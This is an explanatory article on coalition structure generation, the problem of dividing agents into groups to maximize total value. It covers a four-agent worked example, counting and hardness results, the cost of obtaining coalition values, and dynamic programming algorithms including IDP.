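# Dividing agents into coalitions: why exact search becomes intractable and what approximate solvers give up

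## The problem and a four-agent example

Coalition structure generation is the problem of dividing agents into groups to maximize the total value of the groups. An agent can be a company, a robot, a sensor or a piece of software. The problem comes from research on multi-agent systems, a branch of computer science, and takes most of its vocabulary from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups that can make binding agreements. *Subspace-Focused Search Method for Optimal Coalition Structure Generation* (Taguelmimt, Aknine and colleagues, 2026) gives the examples of delivery companies that share deliveries, emergency responders who coordinate an evacuation, and sensors that cover their targets better together than individually.

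Freight companies that work in the same region can reduce some of their wasted truck capacity by planning together. Heavy goods vehicles in the UK use 61% of their weight capacity and travel 30% of their distance empty, according to figures cited in *Coalitional Bargaining via Reinforcement Learning* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023). *Analysis of Building Coalitions and Savings Sharing* (Audy, D'Amours and Rönnqvist, 2009) studied eight forest companies in southern Sweden that could barter wood, so that a mill takes logs from a nearby harvest area even if another company owns them. They could also combine trips, so that a truck that has delivered one company's logs carries another company's load on the way back. The data covered one month of transport between 898 supply points and 101 demand points. Planning software computed the transport cost for each company alone and for every possible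 group of two or more. The value of a group was the total cost of its members planning separately minus the cost of their joint plan. *Cost allocation in collaborative forest transportation* (Frisk, Göthe-Lundgren and colleagues, 2010) put the possible saving at about 5% from better planning inside each company and about another 9% from collaboration.

### Definitions

A coalition is any non-empty group of agents, from a singleton, which has one agent, to the grand coalition, which has all of them. With n agents there are 2^n − 1 coalitions, since each agent is either in or out and the empty group does not count. The eight forest companies therefore have 255 possible coalitions, which correspond to 247 joint plans and eight solo ones.

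A coalition structure is a division of all the agents into coalitions, with each agent in exactly one. The characteristic function v assigns every coalition C a number v(C), its value. The value of a coalition structure CS is the sum over its coalitions,

V(CS) = Σ v(C), for all C in CS,

and the task is to find a structure for which this sum is largest. There may be several.

These definitions rest on two assumptions. The first is that v(C) depends only on who belongs to C, whatever the other agents do. Sandholm, Larson and colleagues (1999), in *Coalition structure generation with worst case guarantees*, note that this fails when, for instance, outsiders use up a resource that the coalition needs. If a coalition's value can vary arbitrarily with how the outsiders are arranged, the value of one structure carries no information about the value of another, and a solver has to check every structure.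 The second assumption is that no agent belongs to two coalitions at once. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *Coalition Formation in LLM Agent Networks*, defend it for teams of language-model agents by arguing that rate limits, computing budgets and limited context windows keep an agent from contributing to several groups during the same task. Other work allows coalitions to overlap, but that is a different problem.

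Most algorithms for the problem also rely on a value oracle, which returns v(C) for any coalition C in one query. In a benchmark, the oracle is a table lookup. But Mak and colleagues point out that in freight, finding the value of even one coalition of delivery firms means solving a vehicle routing problem, which is NP-hard (no known algorithm solves every instance quickly). Computing the values is enough work that *From Necklaces to Coalitions* (2026) is devoted to how the agents should divide it among themselves.

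### Two neighbouring problems

Sandholm and colleagues split coalition formation into three activities. One is choosing the coalition structure, and another is solving the task inside each coalition. For example, after three forest companies join forces, someone still has to decide which truck goes where. The characteristic function gives the value each coalition obtains by solving its task, so these values are inputs to coalition structure generation.

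The remaining activity is dividing the proceeds. *Computational Coalition Formation*, by Elkind, Rahwan and Jennings, observes that agents with a common goal can skip this step and need only find the best split into teams. Selfish agents will want to know their share before they join, and the sharing rule can then change which coalitions form. In the Swedish case, under one of the rules that Audy and colleagues tested, all eight companies together would each save 9.3% of their costs, but leaving out company 1 would save the other seven 9.5% each. Company 1 added to the total saving, but the rule gave it more than it added. When the largest firm chose the partners, it therefore left company 1 out, and part of the possible saving was lost.

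The best structure still matters when agents are selfish. The core, a well-known standard of stability, requires a division of rewards under which no group could do better by forming its own coalition. A division can meet that standard only if the agents have formed a structure with the highest possible total value, so finding a stable outcome of this kind requires solving coalition structure generation.

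### When the answer is obvious

Some characteristic functions make search unnecessary. A function v is superadditive if merging two coalitions never lowers their total value, so that v(S ∪ T) ≥ v(S) + v(T) for any disjoint coalitions S and T. Any structure can then be merged step by step into the grand coalition without lowering the total, so the grand coalition is at least as good as every other structure. A function is subadditive if merging never raises the total, so that v(S ∪ T) ≤ v(S) + v(T). Any structure can then be split into singletons without lowering the total, so the singletons are optimal.

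There is an old argument that nearly every real situation is superadditive: a merged group can always let its two halves carry on as before, so it should never do worse. Sandholm and colleagues reply that forming and running a coalition has costs. Members have to communicate, and competitors who cooperate may face antitrust penalties. The larger group also has a harder planning problem, and may lack the time or computing power to solve it well. Sandholm and Lesser, in *Coalitions among computationally bounded agents*, studied this planning difficulty in theory and in experiments on vehicle routing data from five dispatch centres. The best coalition structure depends on the agents' algorithms and on the price of computation.

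The Swedish companies' experience supports the reply. Their calculated savings were superadditive, so all eight should have joined. They agreed on a scheme with savings of up to 14.2%, but Basso, D'Amours and colleagues report in *A survey on obstacles and difficulties of practical implementation of horizontal collaboration* that the companies never put it into practice. Three of them ran a short, successful trial with a research organisation as neutral coordinator, but it ended when nobody could find a replacement for that organisation. Some of the firms then went on cooperating in pairs, for smaller savings, because two firms can exchange volumes of wood without paying each other. Basso and colleagues report that the workable number of partners in logistics is rarely more than two or three. As far as anyone knows, the planning software computed transport costs correctly, but its inputs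 did not include the cost of keeping eight competitors in one arrangement. Guajardo and Rönnqvist (2015), in *Operations research models for coalition structure in collaborative logistics*, address this difficulty by capping the number of firms in a coalition.

v can also include the cost directly. Guo and colleagues score each language-model agent on three skills. They value a coalition by averaging its best score on each skill and subtracting 0.15·k^1.3, where k is the number of members. In their three-agent example, one pair is worth 0.21 and the grand coalition only 0.07, although the grand coalition has the better skills. They use this to show that a bigger group can be worse. The same formula gives the three agents about 0.31, 0.30 and 0.34 on their own, so every merger loses value. The example is therefore subadditive, and three singletons maximize V(CS).

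In cases between the two extremes, some mergers raise the total value and others lower it, so finding the best division requires an algorithm. The optimum may still be the grand coalition or the singletons, but nobody can know that in advance.

### Four agents, fifteen structures

*Coalition Structure Generation*, a 2015 survey by Rahwan, Michalak and colleagues, uses an example with four agents, and so 15 coalitions, which is small enough to follow the methods by hand. The last column below, added here, gives each coalition's value minus the total value of its members as singletons.

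| Coalition | Value v(C) | Members as singletons | Gain from joining |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1} | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| {2} | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| {3} | 25 | 25 | 0 |
| {4} | 45 | 45 | 0 |
| {1,2} | 50 | 70 | −20 |
| {1,3} | 60 | 55 | +5 |
| {1,4} | 80 | 75 | +5 |
| {2,3} | 55 | 65 | −10 |
| {2,4} | 70 | 85 | −15 |
| {3,4} | 80 | 70 | +10 |
| {1,2,3} | 90 | 95 | −5 |
| {1,2,4} | 120 | 115 | +5 |
| {1,3,4} | 100 | 100 | 0 |
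| {2,3,4} | 115 | 110 | +5 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 140 | 140 | 0 |

Three of the six pairs gain by joining and three lose, so the function is neither superadditive nor subadditive. Adding an agent to a coalition does always raise that coalition's value, which is a weaker property. Elkind and colleagues call such games monotone. Monotonicity is not a reason to form the grand coalition, because an agent can add less to a coalition than it is worth alone. Agent 2 raises the value of {3,4} from 80 to 115, a gain of 35, but is worth 40 alone.

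Four agents happen to have as many coalition structures as coalitions, 15 of each. With five or more agents, the structures far outnumber the coalitions. The size pattern of a structure is the list of its coalition sizes.

| Size pattern | Coalition structure | Sum | V(CS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | {1,2,3,4} | 140 | 140 |
| 1, 3 | {1}, {2,3,4} | 30 + 115 | 145 |
| 1, 3 | {2}, {1,3,4} | 40 + 100 | 140 |
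| 1, 3 | {3}, {1,2,4} | 25 + 120 | 145 |
| 1, 3 | {4}, {1,2,3} | 45 + 90 | 135 |
| 2, 2 | {1,2}, {3,4} | 50 + 80 | 130 |
| 2, 2 | {1,3}, {2,4} | 60 + 70 | 130 |
| 2, 2 | {1,4}, {2,3} | 80 + 55 | 135 |
| 1, 1, 2 | {1}, {2}, {3,4} | 30 + 40 + 80 | **150** |
| 1, 1, 2 | {1}, {3}, {2,4} | 30 + 25 + 70 | 125 |
| 1, 1, 2 | {1}, {4}, {2,3} | 30 + 45 + 55 | 130 |
| 1, 1, 2 | {2}, {3}, {1,4} | 40 + 25 + 80 | 145 |
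| 1, 1, 2 | {2}, {4}, {1,3} | 40 + 45 + 60 | 145 |
| 1, 1, 2 | {3}, {4}, {1,2} | 25 + 45 + 50 | 120 |
| 1, 1, 1, 1 | {1}, {2}, {3}, {4} | 30 + 40 + 25 + 45 | 140 |

The winner is {1}, {2}, {3,4} with 150. Both of the obvious candidates, everyone together and everyone apart, reach only 140.

The gains explain why. Every structure contains each agent once, so its value is 140 (the total for the four singletons) plus the gains of its coalitions. Five coalitions have a positive gain: {1,3}, {1,4}, {3,4}, {1,2,4} and {2,3,4}. Any two of them share an agent, so a structure can include at most one, and the best choice is the one with the largest gain, {3,4}. With more agents, a structure can include several profitable coalitions. Choosing the most profitable one may then rule out two others that share members with it, and a solver has to resolve these conflicts.

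### Terms for solvers and their guarantees

An exact solver always returns an optimal structure if it runs to completion. An anytime solver can be stopped early and returns the best structure it has found so far. Some solvers are both exact and anytime. A heuristic is a rule that tends to find good structures quickly, without guaranteeing their quality.

The bound β is a proven upper limit on the ratio of the optimal value to the value found, so β = 1 means that the structure is certainly optimal. Suppose a solver stops with one of the structures worth 145. The true ratio is 150/145, about 1.03, but the solver has not established that the optimum is 150, so it has to prove an upper limit on the optimum instead. A crude limit comes from dividing each coalition's value equally among its members and taking the largest share each agent gets in any coalition, which is 40, 40, 40 and 45 for agents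 1 to 4. No structure can be worth more than the sum of these shares, 165, so β = 165/145, or about 1.14. A solver can therefore find a nearly optimal structure, or even the optimal one, without being able to prove it.

Ratios like this make sense only if values are not negative, which most of the literature assumes. For games with negative values, Sandholm and colleagues suggest subtracting the lowest coalition value from every value, and call the resulting game equivalent to the original. That is not quite right here, because the shift favours structures with many coalitions. Adding 20 to every value in the four-agent instance raises the four singletons to a total of 220, but {1}, {2}, {3,4} to only 210. Adding a fixed amount per member avoids this, since every structure's total then rises equally, though the ratio behind β still changes.

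O-notation, the usual way to state running times, describes how the work grows with the size of the problem. An algorithm takes O(2^n) steps if, for some constant c and all large enough n, it needs at most c·2^n steps. The notation omits c, which depends on the machine and the programming. Going from 20 agents to 40 multiplies n² by four, from 400 to 1,600, but multiplies 2^n by about a million, from roughly a million to roughly a trillion. Throughout, n is the number of agents, not the length of the input, so just reading each coalition's value once takes O(2^n) steps.

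## Three separate sources of intractability

Coalition structure generation is difficult for three separate reasons. The number of coalition structures is enormous for 50 agents, the problem is NP-complete, and a solver needs a value for practically every coalition before it can prove anything about its answer. The usual explanation covers only the first two. Changing the problem can remove one of these obstacles without removing the others.

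### Counting the structures

Each added agent roughly doubles the number of coalitions, 2^n − 1. The number of coalition structures is the Bell number B_n, which grows faster and has no equally short formula. One way to compute it is the recurrence

B_(n+1) = Σ (n choose k) · B_k, for k from 0 to n, with B_0 = 1.

The recurrence follows from fixing one of the n + 1 agents and counting structures by k, the number of agents outside its coalition. There are (n choose k) ways to pick those k agents and B_k ways to divide them among themselves. With four agents, agent 1 can be with all three others (1 structure), two of them (3 structures), one of them (3 × 2 = 6 structures) or none (5 structures), for a total of 15.

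Sandholm and colleagues count by the number of coalitions instead. Let Z(n, i) be the number of structures of n agents with exactly i coalitions. The last agent to arrive either joins one of i existing coalitions or starts its own, so

Z(n, i) = i · Z(n − 1, i) + Z(n − 1, i − 1).

For four agents this gives 1, 7, 6 and 1 structures with one, two, three and four coalitions.

| Agents | Coalitions | Coalition structures | Memory at 8 bytes per coalition | Time to list all structures at a billion per second |
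|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 15 | 15 | 120 bytes | 15 nanoseconds |
| 10 | 1,023 | 115,975 | 8.2 kilobytes | 0.1 milliseconds |
| 15 | 32,767 | 1,382,958,545 | 262 kilobytes | 1.4 seconds |
| 20 | 1,048,575 | about 5.2 × 10^13 | 8.4 megabytes | 14 hours |
| 30 | about 1.1 × 10^9 | about 8.5 × 10^23 | 8.6 gigabytes | 27 million years |
| 50 | about 1.1 × 10^15 | about 1.9 × 10^47 | 9.0 petabytes | 6 × 10^30 years |

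The On-Line Encyclopedia of Integer Sequences (OEIS) lists the Bell numbers for up to 20 agents in *Bell or exponential numbers* and the one for 30 agents in *Every fifth Bell number A000110*. dCode's *Bell numbers* gives the one for 50.

The number of coalition structures grows faster than exponentially in the number of agents, n. If n is even and half the agents each start a separate coalition, each of the other n/2 agents can join any of these n/2 coalitions. Every combination of choices gives a different structure, so there are at least (n/2)^(n/2) structures, which eventually exceeds c^n for any fixed c. There are at most n^n structures, because n labels are enough to mark which coalition each agent belongs to.

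Sandholm and colleagues wrote in 1999 that listing every coalition structure was feasible only below about 15 agents. Faster hardware helps very little. If one machine can just handle 15 agents, a machine a thousand times faster can handle 18.

But a problem can have many candidate solutions and still be easy. There are 50^48 ways to connect 50 towns by a road network without redundant roads, far more than there are coalition structures of 50 agents. Yet we can easily find the cheapest such network by repeatedly adding the cheapest road that joins two towns not yet connected. Similarly, superadditive games have as many coalition structures as any other game with the same number of agents, but the grand coalition is always optimal.

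The Bell number shows only that listing every structure is infeasible. Other methods can do better because structures share coalitions. With 20 agents, the values of about 52 trillion structures are all sums of terms from a set of only 1,048,575 coalition values. Any given pair of agents appears as a coalition in 682 billion of these structures, so looking up the pair's value once gives a solver information about all of them.

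### Reading the values

For an arbitrary characteristic function, a solver has to read nearly all of the 2^n − 1 values. Sandholm and colleagues point out that if a solver leaves out even one coalition, the best structure it can still form may be arbitrarily far from the optimum, since the missing coalition may be worth far more than all the others.

In the four-agent example from the previous section, suppose a solver has read every value except v({2,3}) and returns {1}, {2}, {3,4}, worth 150. The best structure that contains {2,3} is {1,4}, {2,3}, worth 80 + v({2,3}). Since v({2,3}) is actually 55, that structure is worth 135 and the solver is right. But the 14 values it has read would be the same if v({2,3}) were 1,420, and then that structure would be worth 1,500, ten times the value of the solver's answer.

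Computer scientists call the general version an adversary argument. An opponent answers the solver's queries and can leave each value undecided until the solver queries it. The solver stops and returns a structure CS with a bound β, meaning that no structure is worth more than β·V(CS). If the solver has not queried some coalition C, and C is not part of CS, the opponent can set v(C) higher than β·V(CS). The earlier answers stay the same, so the solver would still have returned CS. But C and the remaining agents as singletons also form a structure, which is worth at least v(C), so the bound is wrong. The argument works for every finite β, including β = 1, which would mean that CS is optimal.

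A solver can skip querying a coalition that belongs to the structure it returns. For example, if two agents are worth 5 together and agent 1 is worth 10 alone, separating them is optimal as long as agent 2's value alone is not negative. A structure has at most n coalitions, so this exception saves at most n of the 2^n − 1 queries, and it leaves the total value of the returned structure unknown.

Random sampling does not help either. Suppose every coalition is worth 0 except one, chosen at random, which is worth 1. With 30 agents, a solver that makes a million queries has less than a 0.1% chance of finding it.

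The argument rests on premises that may not hold in a real application. One is that coalition values are non-negative, which ensures that the structure containing C is worth at least v(C). Non-negativity matters more once the solver has read every coalition's value, because it then guarantees a finite bound without further search. The optimal structure has at most n coalitions, so a structure containing the most valuable coalition is worth at least 1/n of the optimum.

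The other premise is that the solver has no prior information about v, not even an upper limit. If the four-agent example were known to be monotone, {2,3} could be worth at most 90, the value of {1,2,3}. No structure containing {2,3} could then be worth more than 170, and the solver could prove β = 170/150, or about 1.13, without reading the missing value. Assumptions about how the values arise can help even more. *Near-Optimal Coalition Structures in Polynomial Time* (2025) finds nearly optimal structures quickly and with high probability, but it assumes a simple random model of the values, which an opponent choosing them freely need not follow.

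When coalition values are arbitrary, memory is therefore a more serious limit than the number of structures. Storing the values for 40 agents takes 8.8 terabytes. Taguelmimt and colleagues describe heuristics as the only practical option once there are too many agents. For a solver that has to store every value, this would be true even if searching them took no time.

### What a single value costs

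With a value oracle, each query counts as one step. In an application, a query may itself be a large computation, so the total running time is the number of coalitions times the time it takes to evaluate one.

Freight is the standard example. *Fair Collaborative Vehicle Routing* (Mak, Xu and colleagues, 2023) describes methods that need every coalition's value as intractable for more than six carriers, because each value requires solving a routing problem. The paper puts the number of routing problems for shared deliveries at 2^(n−1). That is right for three carriers but too low for more, because n carriers form 2^n − n − 1 groups of two or more, which is 57 groups for six carriers. Six is not a fixed limit, since the Swedish forest study covered eight companies and so 247 joint plans. The limit depends on how difficult the routing problems are and how long the companies can wait. In the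 paper's model, merging never reduces the total gain, so the grand coalition is optimal without any search. The companies still need the values to decide whom to work with and how to share the gain.

If the routing problems are too large to solve optimally, as they were for Sandholm and Lesser (1997) with data from five dispatch centres, the solver has to work with approximate values. Sandholm and colleagues therefore allow v(C) to be either the best possible result for a coalition or the best result it can reach with limited computation. If each approximate value is at most 5% below the true one and never above it, the structure an exact solver finds using these values is worth at least 95% of the true optimum, however many coalitions it contains.

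A planner that is accurate to within 5% on costs may be much less accurate on savings. Suppose a group's separate plans cost 100 and the best joint plan costs 91, a saving of 9. A joint plan that is 5% too expensive costs about 95.6, which roughly halves the saving.

Finding the value of a team of AI agents can mean running the team. In *HiveMind*, Xia, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied seven language-model agents that trade stocks together: three analysts, three agents that turn the analyses into bullish, bearish or neutral outlooks, and one trader. The value of a coalition is its Sharpe ratio, the average return above the risk-free rate divided by the volatility of the returns. Each evaluation requires paid calls to a language model. A team can trade only if it has the trader, at least one analyst and at least one outlook agent, which leaves 7 × 7 = 49 of the 128 subsets to evaluate. By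 also reusing outputs that teams share, Xia and colleagues cut the number of calls by more than 80%. They used the values to measure each agent's contribution, but a solver looking for the best division could save queries in the same way. Both savings depend on knowing the workflow in advance, which the adversary argument excludes.

Values estimated from test runs are also uncertain. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) measured pairs of language models on 32 tasks and found that on most tasks the pair did worse than its stronger member alone. If tasks are scored pass or fail, a success rate near one half over 32 tasks has a standard error of about 9 percentage points, so two coalitions with similar values can easily be ranked in the wrong order. Testing every coalition from a pool of 20 models on 32 tasks would take over 33 million team runs.

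Agents can share the work of evaluating coalitions. If every agent evaluates all the coalitions it belongs to, the group performs n·2^(n−1) evaluations, which for 20 agents is ten times as many as necessary. *From Necklaces to Coalitions* presents a method that lets each agent work out its share from its identifier and the number of agents, without exchanging messages. No two agents evaluate the same coalition, the shares are almost equal, and each agent evaluates only coalitions it belongs to. The last property matters when agents are selfish, because they have little reason to be careful about a coalition they will never join and may gain by misreporting its value. In tests with up to 25 agents, the method was up to about 5.8 times slower than an earlier one at generating the shares, but the difference becomes negligible when evaluations take a realistic amount of time.

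Sharing the work among n agents divides it by n, but the number of coalitions grows as 2^n. With 30 agents and one second to compute each coalition's value, each agent would be busy for about 414 days.

### Values that depend on the outsiders

So far, a coalition's value has depended only on its members. In a partition function game, it also depends on how the other agents are grouped. Two airlines that form an alliance may earn less if their competitors form one too.

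The number of values is then much larger, and the recurrence for Z(n, i) gives it exactly. Adding one agent to every structure of n agents, in every possible way, produces the B_(n+1) structures of n + 1 agents. The new agent either joins one of the structure's coalitions or stays alone. Staying alone accounts for B_n of the new structures, so there are B_(n+1) − B_n ways to pick a structure and one of its coalitions. For four agents this is 52 − 15 = 37 values instead of 15. For 20 agents it is about 4.2 × 10^14 instead of about a million, and a table that took 8.4 megabytes now takes 3.4 petabytes.

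If these values are arbitrary, a solver has to check every structure, because the last one may be worth arbitrarily more than all the others, as Rahwan and colleagues explain. So in this setting the Bell number does measure the difficulty of the problem.

To restore a bound, it is enough to assume that a merger between outsiders never harms a coalition, which is a weaker condition than complete independence from outsiders. For example, countries that agree to control pollution tend to help their neighbours outside the agreement. Under this assumption, each coalition C reaches its highest value when all the outsiders have merged, so a solver can observe that value in the structure where everyone outside C forms a single coalition. The best of the 2^(n−1) structures with at most two coalitions is within a factor of n of the optimum. For 20 agents, the solver checks 524,288 structures instead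 of 52 trillion.

Now suppose that a merger between outsiders never benefits a coalition C, as when firms collude against their competitors or larger coalitions use up more of a shared resource. C is then worth most when all the outsiders are alone. The solver has to check every structure with at most one coalition of two or more agents. There are 2^n − n of these (Rahwan and colleagues give 2^n − n + 1, but for four agents the count is 12), and the bound is n/2, rounded up. The bound is tighter because the structure in which every agent is alone gives all the singletons their highest values at once. Any singletons in the optimum are together worth no more than that structure, so they count as one group, and every other coalition in the optimum contains at least two agents.

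### Computing the best structure

Even if v depends only on a coalition's members and the solver can read everything it needs, it still has to find the best combination of coalitions. The decision version of this problem is NP-complete.

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems for which a proposed solution can be checked in a number of steps polynomial in the length of the input. An NP-complete problem belongs to this class and is at least as hard as every other problem in it. A polynomial algorithm for any NP-complete problem would give polynomial algorithms for every problem in NP. This would mean that P = NP, which most computer scientists think is false.

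The yes-or-no version of coalition structure generation is to decide whether some structure is worth at least q. Checking a proposed structure is quick because it only requires adding up at most n values. Sandholm and colleagues show that the problem is as hard as any in NP by reducing set packing to it. Set packing, which Richard Karp had already proved NP-complete, is the problem of deciding whether a given family of sets contains q sets, no two of which share an element.

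The reduction turns the elements into agents and makes a coalition worth 1 if it is one of the sets in the family and 0 otherwise. The family then contains q disjoint sets exactly when some coalition structure is worth at least q. Any q disjoint sets from the family, with the remaining agents as singletons, form a structure worth at least q. Conversely, a structure worth at least q has at least q coalitions worth 1, and these are disjoint sets from the family.

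In the family {1,2,3}, {1,4}, {2,5} and {3,6}, a solver that picks {1,2,3} can pick no other set, while a solver that skips it can pick all three pairs. The same conflict between overlapping coalitions arose in the four-agent example, where the coalitions also differed in value. Auctioneers face this problem when bidders bid on bundles of items, because two winning bundles cannot include the same item. Sandholm and colleagues note that when coalition values are known, coalition structure generation is identical to choosing the winners of such an auction.

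A good approximate answer can also be hard to find. Let z be the number of coalitions listed in the input, with all others worth 0. Sandholm and colleagues cite a result that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee a value within a factor of z^(1−ε) of the optimum, for any ε > 0, unless NP problems have fast randomized algorithms. Simply choosing the single most valuable coalition guarantees a factor of z. It also guarantees a factor of n, the number of agents, so the instances that make approximation this hard must have roughly as many agents as listed coalitions, or more.

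### How the input changes the hardness result

The set-packing example has six agents and so 63 coalitions, but the input lists only four coalitions. The proof depends on the input being this short. A family of 100 sets over 50 elements fits on a page, whereas the full table of coalition values takes 9 petabytes. Writing out that table would take exponential time, so the reduction does not work if the solver must receive one.

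With the full table as input, the problem is in fact polynomial. Dynamic programming, which considers every way of splitting every coalition in two, takes O(3^n) steps. Let N = 2^n be the length of the table, ignoring the missing entry for the empty group. Since 3 = 2^1.585, the running time is

3^n = (2^n)^1.585 = N^1.585,

which is less than quadratic in the length of the input. Sandholm and colleagues call this polynomial only in a trivial sense, as the input itself is exponential in the number of agents. Even listing every structure looks less extreme by this measure. It takes about N^2.3 steps for 20 agents and N^3.1 for 50, though the exponent keeps rising, so listing is not a polynomial method.

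Rahwan and colleagues state the NP-completeness result for a solver with oracle access to v. That is correct in the sense that someone who has the list of sets can look up the answer to each query. For a pure oracle, however, the adversary argument gives the stronger result that an exact solver needs at least 2^n − 1 − n queries in the worst case, whether or not P = NP.

The hardness proof adds the most when v has a short description that the solver can read in full. Suppose each pair of agents has a positive or negative weight, and a coalition is worth the sum of the weights of its pairs. With 50 agents there are 1,225 weights, and a solver that has read them can compute the value of every coalition, so an opponent has no values left to hide. *Coalition Structure Generation over Graphs* (2014) reports that the problem is NP-hard even for values this simple.

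When the values are arbitrary and given in a table, the N^1.585 steps (3^n for n agents) limit how many agents can be handled in practice. At a billion steps per second, the computation takes 3.5 seconds for 20 agents, 57 hours for 30 and 385 years for 40.

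## Exact solution by dynamic programming

Dynamic programming finds the best division of a set of agents by first finding the best divisions of smaller groups and storing the answers. The algorithm originated in corporate tax planning. According to Michalak, Rahwan and colleagues (2015) in *A Hybrid Exact Algorithm for Complete Set Partitioning*, several US states, such as Ohio, let a corporation file its unemployment compensation payments either for each subsidiary or for groups of subsidiaries, and the total depended on the grouping. Yun Yeh (1986) presented the algorithm in *A dynamic programming approach to the complete set partitioning problem*, and auction researchers later rediscovered it.

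### Every part of an optimal structure is optimal

The algorithm relies on the fact that any selection of coalitions from an optimal coalition structure is an optimal division of the agents in those coalitions.

Rahwan and colleagues prove this with an exchange argument. The coalitions in an optimal division of a group C can be split into two collections, one covering the agents C' and the other covering the remaining agents C''. The value of the division is the sum of the values of the two collections. If C' had a better division than the one in use, swapping it in would raise the total, since the coalitions in C'' would keep their values. This contradicts the assumption that the original division of C was optimal.

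In the four-agent example, the optimal structure is {1}, {2}, {3,4}, so {2}, {3,4} must be the best division of agents 2, 3 and 4. It is worth 120, and the other four divisions are worth 115, 110, 100 and 95.

The proof requires that a coalition's value depend only on its members. In a partition function game, rearranging C' could change the values of the coalitions in C'', so the swap might not raise the total.

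Combining the best divisions of two groups does not always give the best division of all the agents. The best division of agents 1 and 3 is worth 60 and the best division of agents 2 and 4 is worth 85, for a total of 145, but the best division of all four agents is worth 150. A solver therefore has to try different ways of splitting the agents into two groups.

### The recurrence and a full run

Let f(C) be the value of the best division of C. For a single agent, f(C) = v(C). For a larger coalition,

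f(C) = max{ v(C), max [ f(C') + f(C'') ] },

where the inner maximum is over all ways to split C into two non-empty parts C' and C''. Two-way splits are enough, because any division into three or more coalitions consists of one coalition and a division of everyone else, and f already covers the best division of everyone else.

The algorithm works through the coalitions from smallest to largest, so f is already known for both parts of every split it considers. In the four-agent example, the singletons have f = 30, 40, 25 and 45. The rest of the run follows.

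| Coalition C | v(C) | Two-way splits, with f(C') + f(C'') | f(C) |
|---|---|---|---|
| {1,2} | 50 | {1}, {2}: 70 | 70 |
| {1,3} | 60 | {1}, {3}: 55 | 60 |
| {1,4} | 80 | {1}, {4}: 75 | 80 |
| {2,3} | 55 | {2}, {3}: 65 | 65 |
| {2,4} | 70 | {2}, {4}: 85 | 85 |
| {3,4} | 80 | {3}, {4}: 70 | 80 |
| {1,2,3} | 90 | {1}, {2,3}: 95; {2}, {1,3}: 100; {3}, {1,2}: 95 | 100 |
| {1,2,4} | 120 | {1}, {2,4}: 115; {2}, {1,4}: 120; {4}, {1,2}: 115 | 120 |
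| {1,3,4} | 100 | {1}, {3,4}: 110; {3}, {1,4}: 105; {4}, {1,3}: 105 | 110 |
| {2,3,4} | 115 | {2}, {3,4}: 120; {3}, {2,4}: 110; {4}, {2,3}: 110 | 120 |
| {1,2,3,4} | 140 | {1}, {2,3,4}: 150; {2}, {1,3,4}: 150; {3}, {1,2,4}: 145; {4}, {1,2,3}: 145; {1,2}, {3,4}: 150; {1,3}, {2,4}: 145; {1,4}, {2,3}: 145 | **150** |

The optimal value is 150. To recover the structure, the algorithm also records the best choice for each coalition and then follows these records down from the grand coalition. Three splits of the grand coalition tie at 150. Suppose the algorithm recorded the split into {1,2} and {3,4}. The best choice recorded for {1,2} is to split it and for {3,4} is to keep it whole, so the resulting structure is {1}, {2}, {3,4}. The other two splits lead to the same structure.

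The coalition structure {1,2}, {3,4} is worth 130, less than the grand coalition. Splitting the agents into {1,2} and {3,4} still scores 150, because f({1,2}) already includes the gain from separating agents 1 and 2.

### Counting the operations

A coalition of s agents has 2^(s−1) − 1 two-way splits. Each agent can go to either side, which gives 2^s arrangements. Half of these are duplicates with the sides exchanged, and one of the remainder leaves a side empty. Counting the option of not splitting as well, the algorithm considers 2^(s−1) candidates for each coalition of size s. The total is

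Σ (n choose s) · 2^(s−1), for s from 1 to n, = (3^n − 1)/2.

The equality comes from the binomial theorem, by which the sum of (n choose s) · 2^s from s = 0 to n is (2 + 1)^n. Subtracting the s = 0 term, which is 1, and halving the result gives the formula. The base is 3 because each agent can be in C', in C'', or outside C.

For four agents, the total is 4·1 + 6·2 + 4·4 + 1·8 = 40, made up of 15 coalition values and 25 splits. There are only 15 coalition structures, so listing them all would be quicker. Dynamic programming has the lower count when there are eight or more agents.

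| Agents | Candidates, (3^n − 1)/2 | Coalition structures |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 40 | 15 |
| 8 | 3,280 | 4,140 |
| 20 | 1,743,392,200 | about 5.2 × 10^13 |
| 30 | about 1.0 × 10^14 | about 8.5 × 10^23 |

With 20 agents there are about 30,000 times fewer candidates than structures, and with 30 agents about eight billion times fewer.

### No answer until the end

The algorithm does not consider a division of all the agents until its last step, when it computes f for the grand coalition. Before then, it has found the best divisions of many smaller groups but has not compared any ways of combining them into a complete structure. With 20 agents, the last step accounts for only 0.03% of the candidates, so a user who stops the program after 99.9% of the work gets no structure.

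One can assemble a coalition structure from the stored results at any time, but the plain algorithm doesn't show how good it is. Variants with additional bookkeeping can stop early and still prove a bound. The plain algorithm's running time doesn't depend on the coalition values, so an instance with an obvious answer takes as long as any other of the same size.

### Splits that can be skipped

In the final row of the table, the same optimum came up in three ways, so some of the work was redundant. The coalition structure graph, which Sandholm and colleagues introduced, shows where. Each node is a coalition structure, and an edge connects two structures if splitting one coalition in two turns one structure into the other. The grand coalition is at the bottom and the singletons are at the top.

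Dynamic programming evaluates every move that splits one coalition into two, then follows the best moves from the grand coalition to an optimal structure. A structure with k coalitions can be reached directly from k(k−1)/2 others, one for each pair of its coalitions that could have come from a split. With four agents, 18 paths lead from the grand coalition to the structure in which each agent is alone.

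If the algorithm skips some splits, it still finds the best coalition structure among those it can reach with the remaining ones. Any node could be the optimum, so the algorithm keeps its guarantee as long as each node can still be reached by at least one path.

*An Improved Dynamic Programming Algorithm for Coalition Structure Generation* (Rahwan and Jennings, 2008) uses this idea in an algorithm called IDP. IDP evaluates every split of the grand coalition, but it evaluates a split of a smaller coalition only if neither part has more agents than there are outside that coalition.

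This preserves a path from the grand coalition to every structure. In any structure with at least three coalitions, neither of the two smallest is larger than any third coalition, so neither has more agents than there are outside the pair. IDP therefore evaluates the split that reverses a merger of the two. Repeatedly merging the two smallest coalitions eventually leaves two, and IDP evaluates the split of the grand coalition into those two. Reversing the mergers gives a path from the grand coalition to the original structure.

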